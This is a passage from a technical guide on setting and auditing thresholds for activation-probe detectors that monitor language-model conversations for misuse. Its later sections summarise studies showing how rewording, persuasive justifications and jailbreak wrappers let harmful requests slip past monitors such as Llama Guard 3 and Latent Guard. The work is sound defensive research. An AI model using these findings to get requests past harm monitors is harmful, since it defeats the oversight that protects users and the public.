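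The guarantee's weakness is that it covers only the total. If one detector's negatives have a heavy upper tail, that detector can use up nearly the whole budget and raise the threshold for the other 99. The operator should therefore count false alarms by concept and give any detector that causes most of them a stricter threshold of its own.

### Rules that combine several detectors

In many banks of detectors, a single detector firing does not raise an alarm, since a conversation doesn't need review just because it is about, say, tax. In Rozenfeld and colleagues' system, an alarm requires one of nine rules to be true, so a false-alarm budget applies to the nine rules, not the 23 detectors. The phishing rule, for example, requires Create Content and at least one of three others: telling the user to click something, telling the user to provide something, or Personal Information.

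Suppose that the Taxation and Threat detectors each have an FPR of 1% and a recall of 75% per conversation, and that they err independently. A rule that requires both to fire has an FPR of 0.01% on conversations that contain neither concept, but it catches only 56% of those that contain both. If looser thresholds give each detector an FPR of 10% and a recall of 96%, the rule's recall rises to 92% and its FPR on conversations with neither concept rises to 1%. But the rule then fires on 9.6% of conversations about tax that contain no threat, because only the Threat detector has to err. The most informative negatives for such a rule are therefore conversations that contain all but one of its concepts.

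Allowing alternatives within a rule makes false positives more likely. The rule for romance scams has three conditions, one of which is met if any of eight concepts is detected. If each of the eight detectors had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, they would wrongly satisfy that condition in 7.7% of conversations.

Rozenfeld and colleagues count a concept as present if its detector fires on any token in a window, which in their experiments is usually the whole conversation. To calibrate the thresholds, they compared recall and FPR on 50 misuse conversations from each of the nine categories, plus 20 verified dialogues for each concept. With only 20 positives per concept, each recall estimate has a wide margin of error.

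On harmless conversations written to resemble the misuse, the rules had FPRs between 0% and 2% when monitoring Mistral-7B. The FPR was 8.8% on UltraChat, a set of ordinary chatbot conversations, and 0.8% on DialogueSum, a set of everyday dialogues. An operator with traffic like UltraChat would get a false alarm on about one conversation in 11.

Several things could explain the elevenfold difference. Chatbot answers tend to be long, and each extra token gives a rule another chance to fire. Four of the nine rules also require Create Content, which is common in requests to a chatbot. And if any rule firing counts as a false alarm, nine independent rules with an FPR of 1% each are enough to give 8.6%. Three tables in the paper also give different FPRs for the e-commerce rule (0%, 4% and 14%), probably because the thresholds or test conversations differed.

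For rules that require several concepts at once, Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a continuous score, the geometric mean of the detectors' probabilities:

$$S_R = \Big(\prod_{c \in C_R} P(c)\Big)^{1/|C_R|}$$

Here $C_R$ is the set of concepts in rule $R$. Two probabilities of 0.9 give a score of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.10, so a single missing concept can lower the score sharply. Because the score ranks conversations, an operator can set a threshold for the whole rule directly on the scores of negative conversations, which accounts for any dependence between the detectors. The score is not the probability that all the concepts are present, which would be 0.81 for two independent concepts at 0.9.

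Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, also apply logical rules to detected concepts. They start from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, and build each concept from one or more features. Rules then combine concepts, so that Bridge, San Francisco and USA together imply Golden Gate Bridge. Each concept $c$ has its own threshold $\tau_c$, which maximises balanced accuracy on labelled tokens:

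$$\tau_c \in \arg\max_{\tau \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{TPR}_c(\tau) + \text{TNR}_c(\tau)\big)$$

The true-negative rate (TNR) is one minus the FPR, so this threshold is the same as the Youden threshold and also produces many false alarms for rare concepts. If a person picks the features by hand and has no labels, the threshold defaults to zero.

Helff and colleagues use the same threshold $\tau_c$ for single tokens and for whole texts. For a whole text, they compare it by default with the mean token score. If a concept scores 5 on ten tokens out of 100 and 0 on the rest, a threshold of 1 detects it on each of the ten tokens but misses it in the whole text, because the mean is only 0.5. They report that the complete system clearly outperforms its baselines on four benchmarks, but this comparison doesn't show how good the thresholds are.

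### What a hierarchy requires

In a hierarchy, a text that is positive for one concept is also positive for every concept above it, and a text that is negative for a concept is also negative for every concept below it. For example, every text about tax is also about finance. *Gene Ontology consistent protein function prediction* describes the same constraint for the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of protein functions arranged from general to specific, and calls it the true path rule.

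The calibration labels must follow this rule first. Suppose 5% of texts are about finance, including the 1% about tax, and the Finance detector has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 5%. If the operator mistakenly labels tax texts as negatives for Finance, the measured FPR rises to 5.9%, and the operator may raise the threshold unnecessarily.

Probabilities have to follow the rule too, so a text can't be more likely to be about tax than about finance. If the concepts under one parent exclude each other, as in the synthetic activations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, their probabilities can't add up to more than the parent's.

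Calibrating each classifier separately doesn't ensure that a child concept's probability is no higher than its parent's. Obozinski, Lanckriet and colleagues (2008), in *Consistent probabilistic outputs for protein function prediction*, trained separate classifiers for 2,931 Gene Ontology terms and calibrated them with logistic regression. On 2,000 held-out proteins, the child had a higher probability than its parent in 10.96% of 8.83 million parent-child pairs. Most of the differences were small, but 4,645 exceeded 0.5, an average of more than two per protein.

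*Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) points out that if a child's score never exceeds its parent's, the decisions are consistent at any threshold. This holds when both concepts share a threshold. *All Mistakes Are Not Equal* (2022) applies one threshold to every class in a hierarchy. *TwistBytes* (2019), a text classification system, also uses a global threshold, chosen so that the average number of labels per text matches that in the training data, and reports good results.

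Separate thresholds can flag a text for a narrower concept but not the broader one that contains it, even when the probabilities are consistent. Suppose the Finance detector's scores follow Normal(0, 1) for negatives and Normal(3.29, 1) for positives, which gives the 95% recall and 5% FPR at a threshold of 1.645. If the operator sets both detectors to an FPR of 1%, the corrected probability at the threshold is 33% for Finance and 11% for Taxation. A text with a 25% chance of being about finance and a 20% chance of being about tax is then flagged for Taxation but not Finance.

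This will happen often with fixed-FPR thresholds, because a parent is more common than its child, and a higher base rate means a higher probability cut-off at the same FPR. To rule it out, the parent's cut-off must be no higher than the child's. Lowering the Finance cut-off to 11% achieves this but raises its FPR from 1% to 2.9%.

*Ranking hierarchical multi-label classification results with mLPRs* (2022) ranks all pairs of a text and a concept on one scale instead of setting a separate threshold for each concept. It uses the classifier scores and the hierarchy to produce the ranking, in which no child comes before its parent. This suits an operator whose reviewers can read a fixed number of alarms, but it doesn't hold any one detector's FPR at a chosen level.

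### Repairing scores after calibration

Suppose a text gets a probability of 0.4 for Finance and 0.6 for Taxation. There are three simple repairs:

| Repair | Finance | Taxation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the child to the parent | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Raise the parent to the child | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Move both as little as possible | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lowering the child's probability cannot increase its FPR, so an existing certificate for the child stays valid, although recall may fall. If the parent's probability is raised instead, the parent's FPR may increase, and the operator has to certify it again. When the outputs are yes/no decisions, raising means marking every ancestor of a detected child as detected too. Jiang, Nariai and colleagues (2008), in *Integration of relational and hierarchical network information for protein function prediction*, describe this kind of correction as the most common approach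 in their field at the time.

The third repair is a form of isotonic regression. *Hierarchical Ensemble Methods for Protein Function Prediction*, a review, writes it as

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_i (p_i - \hat p_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to } p_{\text{child}} \le p_{\text{parent}}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the calibrated probability of concept $i$ and $p_i$ the repaired one. Isotonic calibration of a single detector uses the same mathematics to make probabilities rise with the score, while here they rise from child to parent. The repair can move both concepts' probabilities, so the operator should apply it to the calibration texts first and set the thresholds on the repaired values.

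Obozinski and colleagues compared 11 repair methods. Many of them lowered precision at a given recall, and methods based on Bayesian networks did worst in the term-by-term evaluation. Isotonic regression usually did better than no repair and almost never did worse. A related method minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, instead of the squared distance. It had the highest precision for the most confident predictions across all terms. The study used support vector machines on protein data, so its results are better evidence for the method in general than for how much, if at all, it would improve activation probes.

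Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz show that the best repair depends on where the child's region lies relative to the rest of its parent. In a small experiment with points in a plane, separate outputs for child and parent worked well when the child's region lay inside the area that the rest of the parent covered. When the two regions were apart, it was better to use one output for the child and one for the rest of the parent, and give the parent the higher of the two. Their network gives each class the highest output among itself and its subclasses, and takes this into account during training. It outperformed earlier methods on 20 benchmarks.

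For a detector bank, this suggests that if tax texts look very different from other finance texts, the operator could train a detector for "other finance" and use the higher of its probability and the tax detector's as the Finance score. Either detector can then cause a false Finance alarm, so the operator has to set the Finance threshold using this combined score.

### Running the child only when the parent fires

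The operator can also prevent contradictions by running the Taxation detector only on texts that the Finance detector passes. Of 100,000 texts, 5,000 are about finance, and the Finance detector passes 4,750 of them. It also passes 5% of the other 95,000, or 4,750 more. If the Finance detector's recall on tax texts is also 95%, 950 of the 9,500 passed texts are about tax, which raises the base rate for Taxation from 1% to 10%.

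The negatives have changed along with the base rate, so correcting for the base rate alone is not enough. Finance texts on other subjects make up 4% of Taxation's negatives in the whole stream but 44% of those that pass. These finance texts probably resemble tax texts, so suppose their Taxation scores follow Normal(1.5, 1), while texts outside finance keep the old distribution. The next table shows the result at the old Taxation threshold of 2.33, assuming the two detectors err independently within each group.

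| Texts | Number | Passed by Finance | Taxation alarms without the gate | Taxation alarms with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About tax | 1,000 | 950 | 750 | 712 |
| Other finance | 4,000 | 3,800 | 817 | 776 |
| Not finance | 95,000 | 4,750 | 950 | 48 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,500 | 2,517 | 1,536 |

The gate removes 981 alarms, only 38 of them correct, and raises precision from 30% to 46%. Without the gate, Finance fires in only 61% of the cases in which Taxation fires. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this share to measure consistency in image models that work with named concepts. Because a model could reach 100% by activating every concept, it compares models with similar numbers of active concepts.

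At a Taxation score of 2.33, the original calibration gives a probability of 11%. Shifting that calibration to the 10% base rate gives 57%, but the true probability among texts that pass the parent is 20%. The operator therefore has to recalibrate the child on labelled texts that have passed the parent. About 9% of Taxation's negatives pass, so the operator needs roughly 3,500 ordinary negatives to collect 299 that pass.

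The threshold also needs resetting, and the operator has to decide whether to measure the FPR over all negatives or only those that pass the gate. At a threshold of 2.33, the Taxation detector fires on 9.6% of the negatives that pass, which is 0.8% of all its negatives. If the target is 1% of all negatives, the threshold can fall to 2.20, and the two detectors together catch 75% of tax texts. Without the gate, the same target needs a threshold of 2.60, and recall is 66%. A simple way to set the threshold is to give every text that fails the gate a Taxation score of minus infinity and calibrate the pair as one detector on ordinary negatives.

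These gains depend on the two detectors making different mistakes. Both read the same activations, so a text outside finance that wrongly triggers one may well trigger the other, and the gate would then remove fewer false alarms.

If the parent Finance detector has 95% recall on 1,000 tax texts, it misses 50 that no Taxation threshold can recover. Two such gates in a row would lose nearly 10% of the tax texts. The loss can be much larger than the parent's overall recall suggests. If the Finance detector catches every other finance text but only 750 of the 1,000 tax texts, its overall recall is still 95%. The operator should therefore measure the parent's recall separately on each child's positives.

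A parent detector can use a lower threshold when it gates texts for its child than when it raises alarms. At an FPR of 1%, the Finance detector would pass only 83% of tax texts. A gate with 99% recall passes about 21% of the stream, and 4.7% of the passed texts are about tax. Probes need little compute, so passing more texts adds little unless the child is a much larger model.

### Narrow concepts

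Children may be harder to detect than their parents. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tested 175 concepts with a method that needs no training. It looks only at whether each number in an activation is positive or negative, and scores each position by how well its sign separates words for the concept from the rest of the vocabulary. For the model Qwen 3.5-4B, they sorted the concepts by the best single position:

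| Tier | Score | Concepts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.85 or more | 14 | physics, country, electronics |
| Solid | 0.80 to 0.85 | 72 | biology, metal, emotion |
| Moderate | 0.75 to 0.80 | 75 | weather, religion, weapon |
| Weak | 0.70 to 0.75 | 14 | bird, sadness, greeting |

Nalagatla and colleagues describe the weak concepts as narrow subtypes (bird, a kind of animal), matters of degree (sadness) or dependent on context (greeting). In another table in the paper, all 175 concepts are at 0.75 or above for the same model and layer, so the exact tiers are doubtful.

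The weakness also applies only to single positions. Detectors that combine many positions reached average AUROCs of 0.995 to 1.000 across four models. On harder negatives from neighbouring concepts, such as food words for an animal detector, AUROC was 0.92 to 1.0. But neither test focuses on telling birds from other animals, which a bird detector must do behind an animal gate. These scores are also for isolated words, and average AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.96 in running text. An operator should therefore test a narrow concept's detector against other concepts under the same parent before relying on its AUROC.

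### Borrowing strength when labels are few

Narrow concepts also tend to have few labelled positives. The operator can still set a threshold for a fixed FPR, which needs only negatives, but the probe, its recall and its probabilities will be uncertain. Related concepts can help reduce this uncertainty.

Sampling from texts that pass the parent concept's gate can reduce the labelling needed to find examples of a child concept. A random sample of 1,000 texts contains about ten on taxation, while 1,000 texts that pass the Finance gate contain about 100. The gated sample leaves out tax texts that the gate misses, so the operator should also label some texts that score below the gate.

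Siblings can steady the calibration. With ten positives and ten negatives, the slope in Platt scaling for Taxation has a standard error of about 1.6. Suppose that the fitted slope is 5, and that for other finance concepts with plenty of labels, the slopes on standardised scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A compromise weights the concept's own estimate by

$$\frac{v}{v + s^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the slopes among the siblings and $s$ is the standard error of the concept's own slope. Here the weight is 0.09, so the slope becomes 3.2. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the standard error falls to 0.5 and the concept's own estimate gets half the weight. As labels accumulate, the siblings matter less and less.

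The parent's weights can also help train the child's probe. The operator can add $\lambda \lVert w_{\text{child}} - w_{\text{parent}} \rVert^2$ to the loss, which pulls the child's weights towards the parent's instead of towards zero, as an ordinary L2 penalty would. The child's probe stays close to the parent's when there are few labels and moves away as the number of labels grows.

Obozinski and colleagues provide some evidence that a hierarchy helps most where labels are scarce. Their Kullback-Leibler repair outperformed all other methods on terms with few known proteins. Other evidence suggests that language models represent related concepts in related ways. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear transformation can largely recover a concept's parent from the middle layers of four models, though the extent varied between models.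 In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to read the depth of items in a tree and the distance between them. The structure was clear in artificial tree-search tasks and weaker in mathematical reasoning. Both studies make borrowing plausible, but neither measures how much it improves a detector.

A probe can also borrow too much from its parent. A Taxation probe that stays too close to the Finance probe will fire on texts about banking and insurance, and negatives from ordinary traffic include too few such texts to reveal the problem. The operator should choose $\lambda$ on held-out texts that include many positives for the sibling concepts.

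## Checking whether thresholds still hold in use

A certified threshold is reliable only while new texts resemble the calibration texts and the model computes the same activations for them. Either condition can fail without a visible error, as with Gao's AgentDojo probe, whose FPR in testing was about twice the upper limit from calibration. An operator therefore has to keep measuring each detector's FPR and recall, and find the cause of any change before adjusting anything.

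### A routine for each concept

1. Record the threshold with the model version, layer, pooling method, alarm unit and calibration data. Keep the calibration texts and their scores too.
2. Track the firing rate, the share of texts on which the detector fires.
3. Rescore the stored texts whenever any part of the system changes.
4. Label a random sample of alarms and a random sample of texts below the threshold.
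5. Report the FPR and recall that these labels imply, with confidence intervals.

Suppose the Taxation detector reads 100,000 texts in a week and fires on 1,740. Reviewers label 400 of these alarms and find that 172 are about tax. At that rate, about 750 of the 1,740 alarms are correct and 990 are false, so the FPR is about 1.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.1%. The reviewers also label 2,000 of the 98,260 texts below the threshold and find five about tax. At that rate, the detector missed about 246 texts about tax, and its recall is about 75%. But the 95% interval for five in 2,000 is 0.08% to 0.58%, or 80 to 573 missed texts, so recall could be anywhere from 57% to 90%.

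Estimating recall therefore takes most of the labels. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps if few positives score very low, but the operator then has to weight the labels as in a base-rate audit. For Threat, even this may not be enough, because a sample of 2,000 random texts below its threshold would contain a missed threat only every other week. The operator can instead rescore a stored collection of known threats. A drop in recall on this collection would show damage from a model update, but the collection can't show that people have started to phrase threats differently.

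### Why the firing rate can't identify the cause

The firing rate depends on the base rate, recall and the FPR, so measuring it alone can't determine all three. The table shows three changes that each raise the Taxation detector's firing rate from 1.7% to 2.5% with the threshold fixed at 2.33.

| What changed | FPR | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 75% | 750 | 990 | 43% |
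| Tax texts rise from 1% to 2% of the stream | 1% | 75% | 1,500 | 980 | 60% |
| Every score rises by 0.2 | 1.7% | 81% | 809 | 1,658 | 33% |
| Positives fall to Normal(2, 1), negatives spread to Normal(0, 1.15) | 2.2% | 37% | 372 | 2,134 | 15% |

When the stream contains more tax texts, the detector works as well as before and more of its alarms are correct. The threshold for a fixed FPR can stay the same, and only the probabilities need correcting for the new base rate. This correction raises the probability at the threshold from 11% to 20%.

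When every score rises by 0.2, the ranking doesn't change, so raising the threshold to 2.53 restores both the 1% FPR and the 75% recall. The operator also has to refit the Platt function, which would otherwise overstate the odds of every text by a factor of 1.8.

No threshold can fix the last case, in which AUROC has fallen from 0.983 to about 0.90, so the operator needs a better probe. Raising the threshold to 2.68 brings the FPR back to 1% but leaves recall at 25%. Lowering it to 1.33 brings recall back to 75% but results in an FPR of 12%.

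A detector's precision can also fall while its firing rate stays the same. If tax texts fell to 0.5% of the stream while the FPR rose to 1.4%, the detector would still fire on 1.7% of texts, but its precision would drop to 22%. For a concept as rare as Threat, doubling the base rate would have the same effect on the firing rate as raising the FPR from 1% to 1.07%.

Rescoring the stored texts is the easiest first step in a diagnosis. If their scores have changed, something in the model or the detector has changed. Unchanged scores mean that the stream has changed, and the operator needs the audit labels to find out how. If FPR and recall on those labels match the old values, the base rate is the likely cause. Otherwise, the operator should find the highest recall available at the target FPR on the new texts to see whether moving the threshold is enough.

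### What a model update does to a threshold

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) replaced a language model with an updated version but kept the same probes for harmful prompts, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate (FPR). They tested 16 public updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases. The FPR at least doubled in ten cases and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case.

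Checking AUROC therefore almost never reveals this problem. Across the layers tested in the first half of the study, a rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved. Shire and Kim instead estimated the FPR from the mean and standard deviation of the new scores on stored harmless prompts, which flagged 92% of these cases and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A general test for any change in the score distribution flagged even more of the large FPR changes but cleared only 54% of the other cases, since many changes in the scores don't affect the FPR much.

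The idea is easy to apply to Taxation if its negatives follow a bell curve. Suppose that after an update the stored negatives have a mean of 0.3 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. The threshold of 2.33 is then only 1.84 standard deviations above the mean, and the FPR has risen from 1% to about 3.3%. This estimate uses every stored score, whereas a direct count at a 1% FPR depends on the roughly ten texts in 1,000 that score above the threshold.

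Resetting the threshold on stored or fresh harmless prompts brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first half of the study, without any new labels. The reset doesn't use the positives, so recall may not return to its old level. If an update raised the scores of Taxation's negatives by 0.5 and didn't change those of its positives, the new threshold would be 2.83. The FPR would return to 1%, but recall would fall from 75% to 57%. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study in which a similar reset worked only if the harmless texts came from the population on which the threshold had been validated.

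### The Entanglement Wall

A threshold can also fail on an unchanged model when the texts differ from those used to set it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested detectors of harmful requests on 450 pairs. Each pair contains a harmful request, such as one about deploying malware, and a near miss, which is a legitimate request on the same topic, such as one about analysing malware after an attack.

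In one part of the study, Schwarz used two detection methods on each of three language models, and set each of the six thresholds to catch 95% of 595 harmful reference requests. Every detector then fired on one of 479 harmless reference requests, or 0.2%. Schwarz applied the six thresholds unchanged to four separate sets of pairs, whose names give the number of pairs:

| Requests | Recall | FPR |
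|---|---|---|
| Reference | 95% | 0.2% |
| Twin-70 | 87–97% | 13–26% |
| Twin-120 | 72–88% | 5–13% |
| Twin-217 | 56–85% | 5–7% |
| Twin-43 | 77–91% | 9–14% |

On three of the four sets, both rates were worse than on the reference requests for every detector. Misplaced thresholds explain only some of this. The detectors still ranked the Twin-70 requests well, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.97. For one of the two methods, the miss rate and FPR on Twin-70 averaged 11 to 14% at the old thresholds and 7 to 9% at new thresholds chosen on other Twin-70 pairs. For the other method, new thresholds made little difference.

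Schwarz's main detectors had a more serious fault. They score requests along the difference between the mean activations of harmful and harmless requests. Their AUROCs were at least 0.996 on a broad test but only 0.70 to 0.86 on Twin-70, where the original thresholds caught 94 to 100% of harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99% of legitimate ones. Even with new thresholds chosen on the Twin-70 pairs, the average error was 23 to 33%. Schwarz then trained new probes on the pairs for three of the models. Their average error on held-out pairs was 4 to 11%, so the activations contained information separating harmful from legitimate requests that the original detectors had not learned.

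The reference FPR of 0.2% is slightly optimistic, because it was measured on the same requests used to set the thresholds. Schwarz also chose the two stronger methods after seeing that they ranked the pairs well, so these methods may do worse on new pairs. Language models wrote the pairs, and real traffic would contain far fewer near misses, so an operator shouldn't expect an overall FPR of 5 to 26%.

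### Comparing harm monitors at the same false-alarm rate

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared 38 activation-based detectors of harmful requests on 15 language models. Their main test used 2,248 reworded requests. The harmful ones contained slang or misspellings, a persuasive justification, or a jailbreak. The harmless ones were either wrapped in the same kind of jailbreak or contained a few alarming words, as in a request for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay.

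For each model, the researchers set every detector's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model refused, a median of 4.5% across models. The models refused a median of 32% of harmful requests. At these thresholds, Latent Guard, a published detector that compares a request's activations with average harmful and harmless ones, flagged 23% of harmful requests when it read the last token of the request. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class flagged 32%.

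Latent Guard did better, at 44%, when it read the last token before the model's reply. At that point its score largely tracked whether the model was about to refuse, so it provides little independent check on the model. Part of the gain also came from refusals that the study's list of phrases missed. Only about 24 flagged harmless requests determined the threshold for a typical model, so small differences between detectors mean little.

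Thresholds set on ordinary prompts did not hold for reworded ones. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar set thresholds to flag about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. At those thresholds, Latent Guard flagged 30 to 40% of the reworded harmless prompts, depending on its training data, and the linear probe flagged 35%.

Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, was the clearest case of a threshold failing while the ranking held. No kind of rewording lowered its AUROC by more than 0.03. But of the harmful requests it flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% when they came with a persuasive justification. The justification lowered their scores below the classifier's usual threshold, though most still scored higher than ordinary harmless prompts. A lower threshold would catch more of these requests but would also flag more harmless prompts. At the threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts,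 Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the reworded harmless ones.

Latent Guard's threshold failed, and so did its ranking of harmful requests above harmless ones. On requests with jailbreak wrapping, its miss rate on harmful requests and its false-positive rate on harmless ones added up to 78% to 96%, depending on the model, compared with 100% for random guessing. Its median AUROC on all the reworded requests was 0.62, so moving the threshold would mostly trade one kind of error for the other.

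### Unequal false-positive rates within one concept

A threshold that holds on average may not hold for every group of users. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) built text classifiers to stop an earlier Claude model from helping with chemical weapons. They chose the thresholds that blocked the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse. The false positive rate on single WildChat questions could be at most 5%.

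On 5,000 random conversations from Claude's users, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for harmless questions about chemistry, even though the concept and thresholds were the same. If chemistry made up 1% of traffic and the classifiers wrongly refused a quarter of it, those refusals would add only 0.25 points to the overall rate.

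An operator should decide in advance which groups matter, such as chemistry students or people who write in a second language, and audit enough negatives from each. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce the harm to one group but lower recall. If the detector can't separate that group's texts from positives, training it on more of those texts is the better remedy.

### What to refit

| Finding | Threshold for a fixed FPR | Probability map | Probe |
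|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate has changed | Keep | Correct the constant | Keep |
| Scores have shifted, ranking still good | Reset | Refit | Keep |
| Recall too low at the target FPR | Reset after retraining | Refit after retraining | Retrain |
| New model version, layer or pooling method | Reset | Refit | Keep if recall holds |

A threshold based on a probability cut-off is an exception to the first row, because it moves with the base rate. After a model update, the operator should make these checks before the new version goes live, since the stored texts are already available. A reset threshold should again come from the certified rule, with enough independent negatives from current traffic. If the operator reuses audit labels to reset a threshold, the labels have to keep their sampling weights. An audit contains a much larger share of high-scoring texts than the stream, so an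 unweighted quantile would put the threshold too high.

A small deviation from the target FPR doesn't justify resetting the threshold. If the audited FPR is 1.2% with an interval from 0.8% to 1.7%, the detector may still be at its 1% target, and changing the threshold would mostly be a response to noise. Labeling more examples is better, unless an FPR of 1.7% would be unacceptable.

### Repeated checks and repeated tuning

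Frequent checks produce false warnings. If an operator tests 23 detectors every week at the 5% level, about one a week will look faulty by chance. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) reports a simulation in which ten successive checks of a well-calibrated model, each at the 5% level, gave a false warning in 21% of runs. Testing at 0.5% each time lowered this to 3%, but this correction requires the operator to fix the number of checks in advance. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a calibration monitor for open-ended use, but it is insensitive soon after deployment, and an alarm alone doesn't show the direction of the change.

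Any such monitor is worth testing on unchanged data first. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), an adapted version of a standard drift monitor raised an alarm on all 90 streams without drift, although the false-alarm allowance was 30% of streams. The original method wasn't designed for continuous monitoring, so this result reflects on the adaptation more than on the method.

Tuning on audit data makes the reported rates look better than the true ones. If the operator moves the threshold until the audited false positive rate is 1%, the audit will show 1% whatever the true rate is. Using the audit data to choose between versions of a detector also inflates the measured recall. Suppose the operator tests ten versions on 40 positives each, and all ten have a true recall of 75%. If their errors were independent, the best version would typically show a recall of about 85%. Versions of one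 detector tend to miss the same texts, so the real bias would be smaller, but it grows with each round of tuning on the same labels.

Schwarz also warns against choosing a threshold from errors on the final test set, and recommends separate data for calibration and evaluation. For a detector in use, the operator can split each audit by source into two halves, refit on one and report rates only from the other. If the operator then uses the second half to choose between versions, that half becomes calibration data, and the next report needs newly labeled examples.
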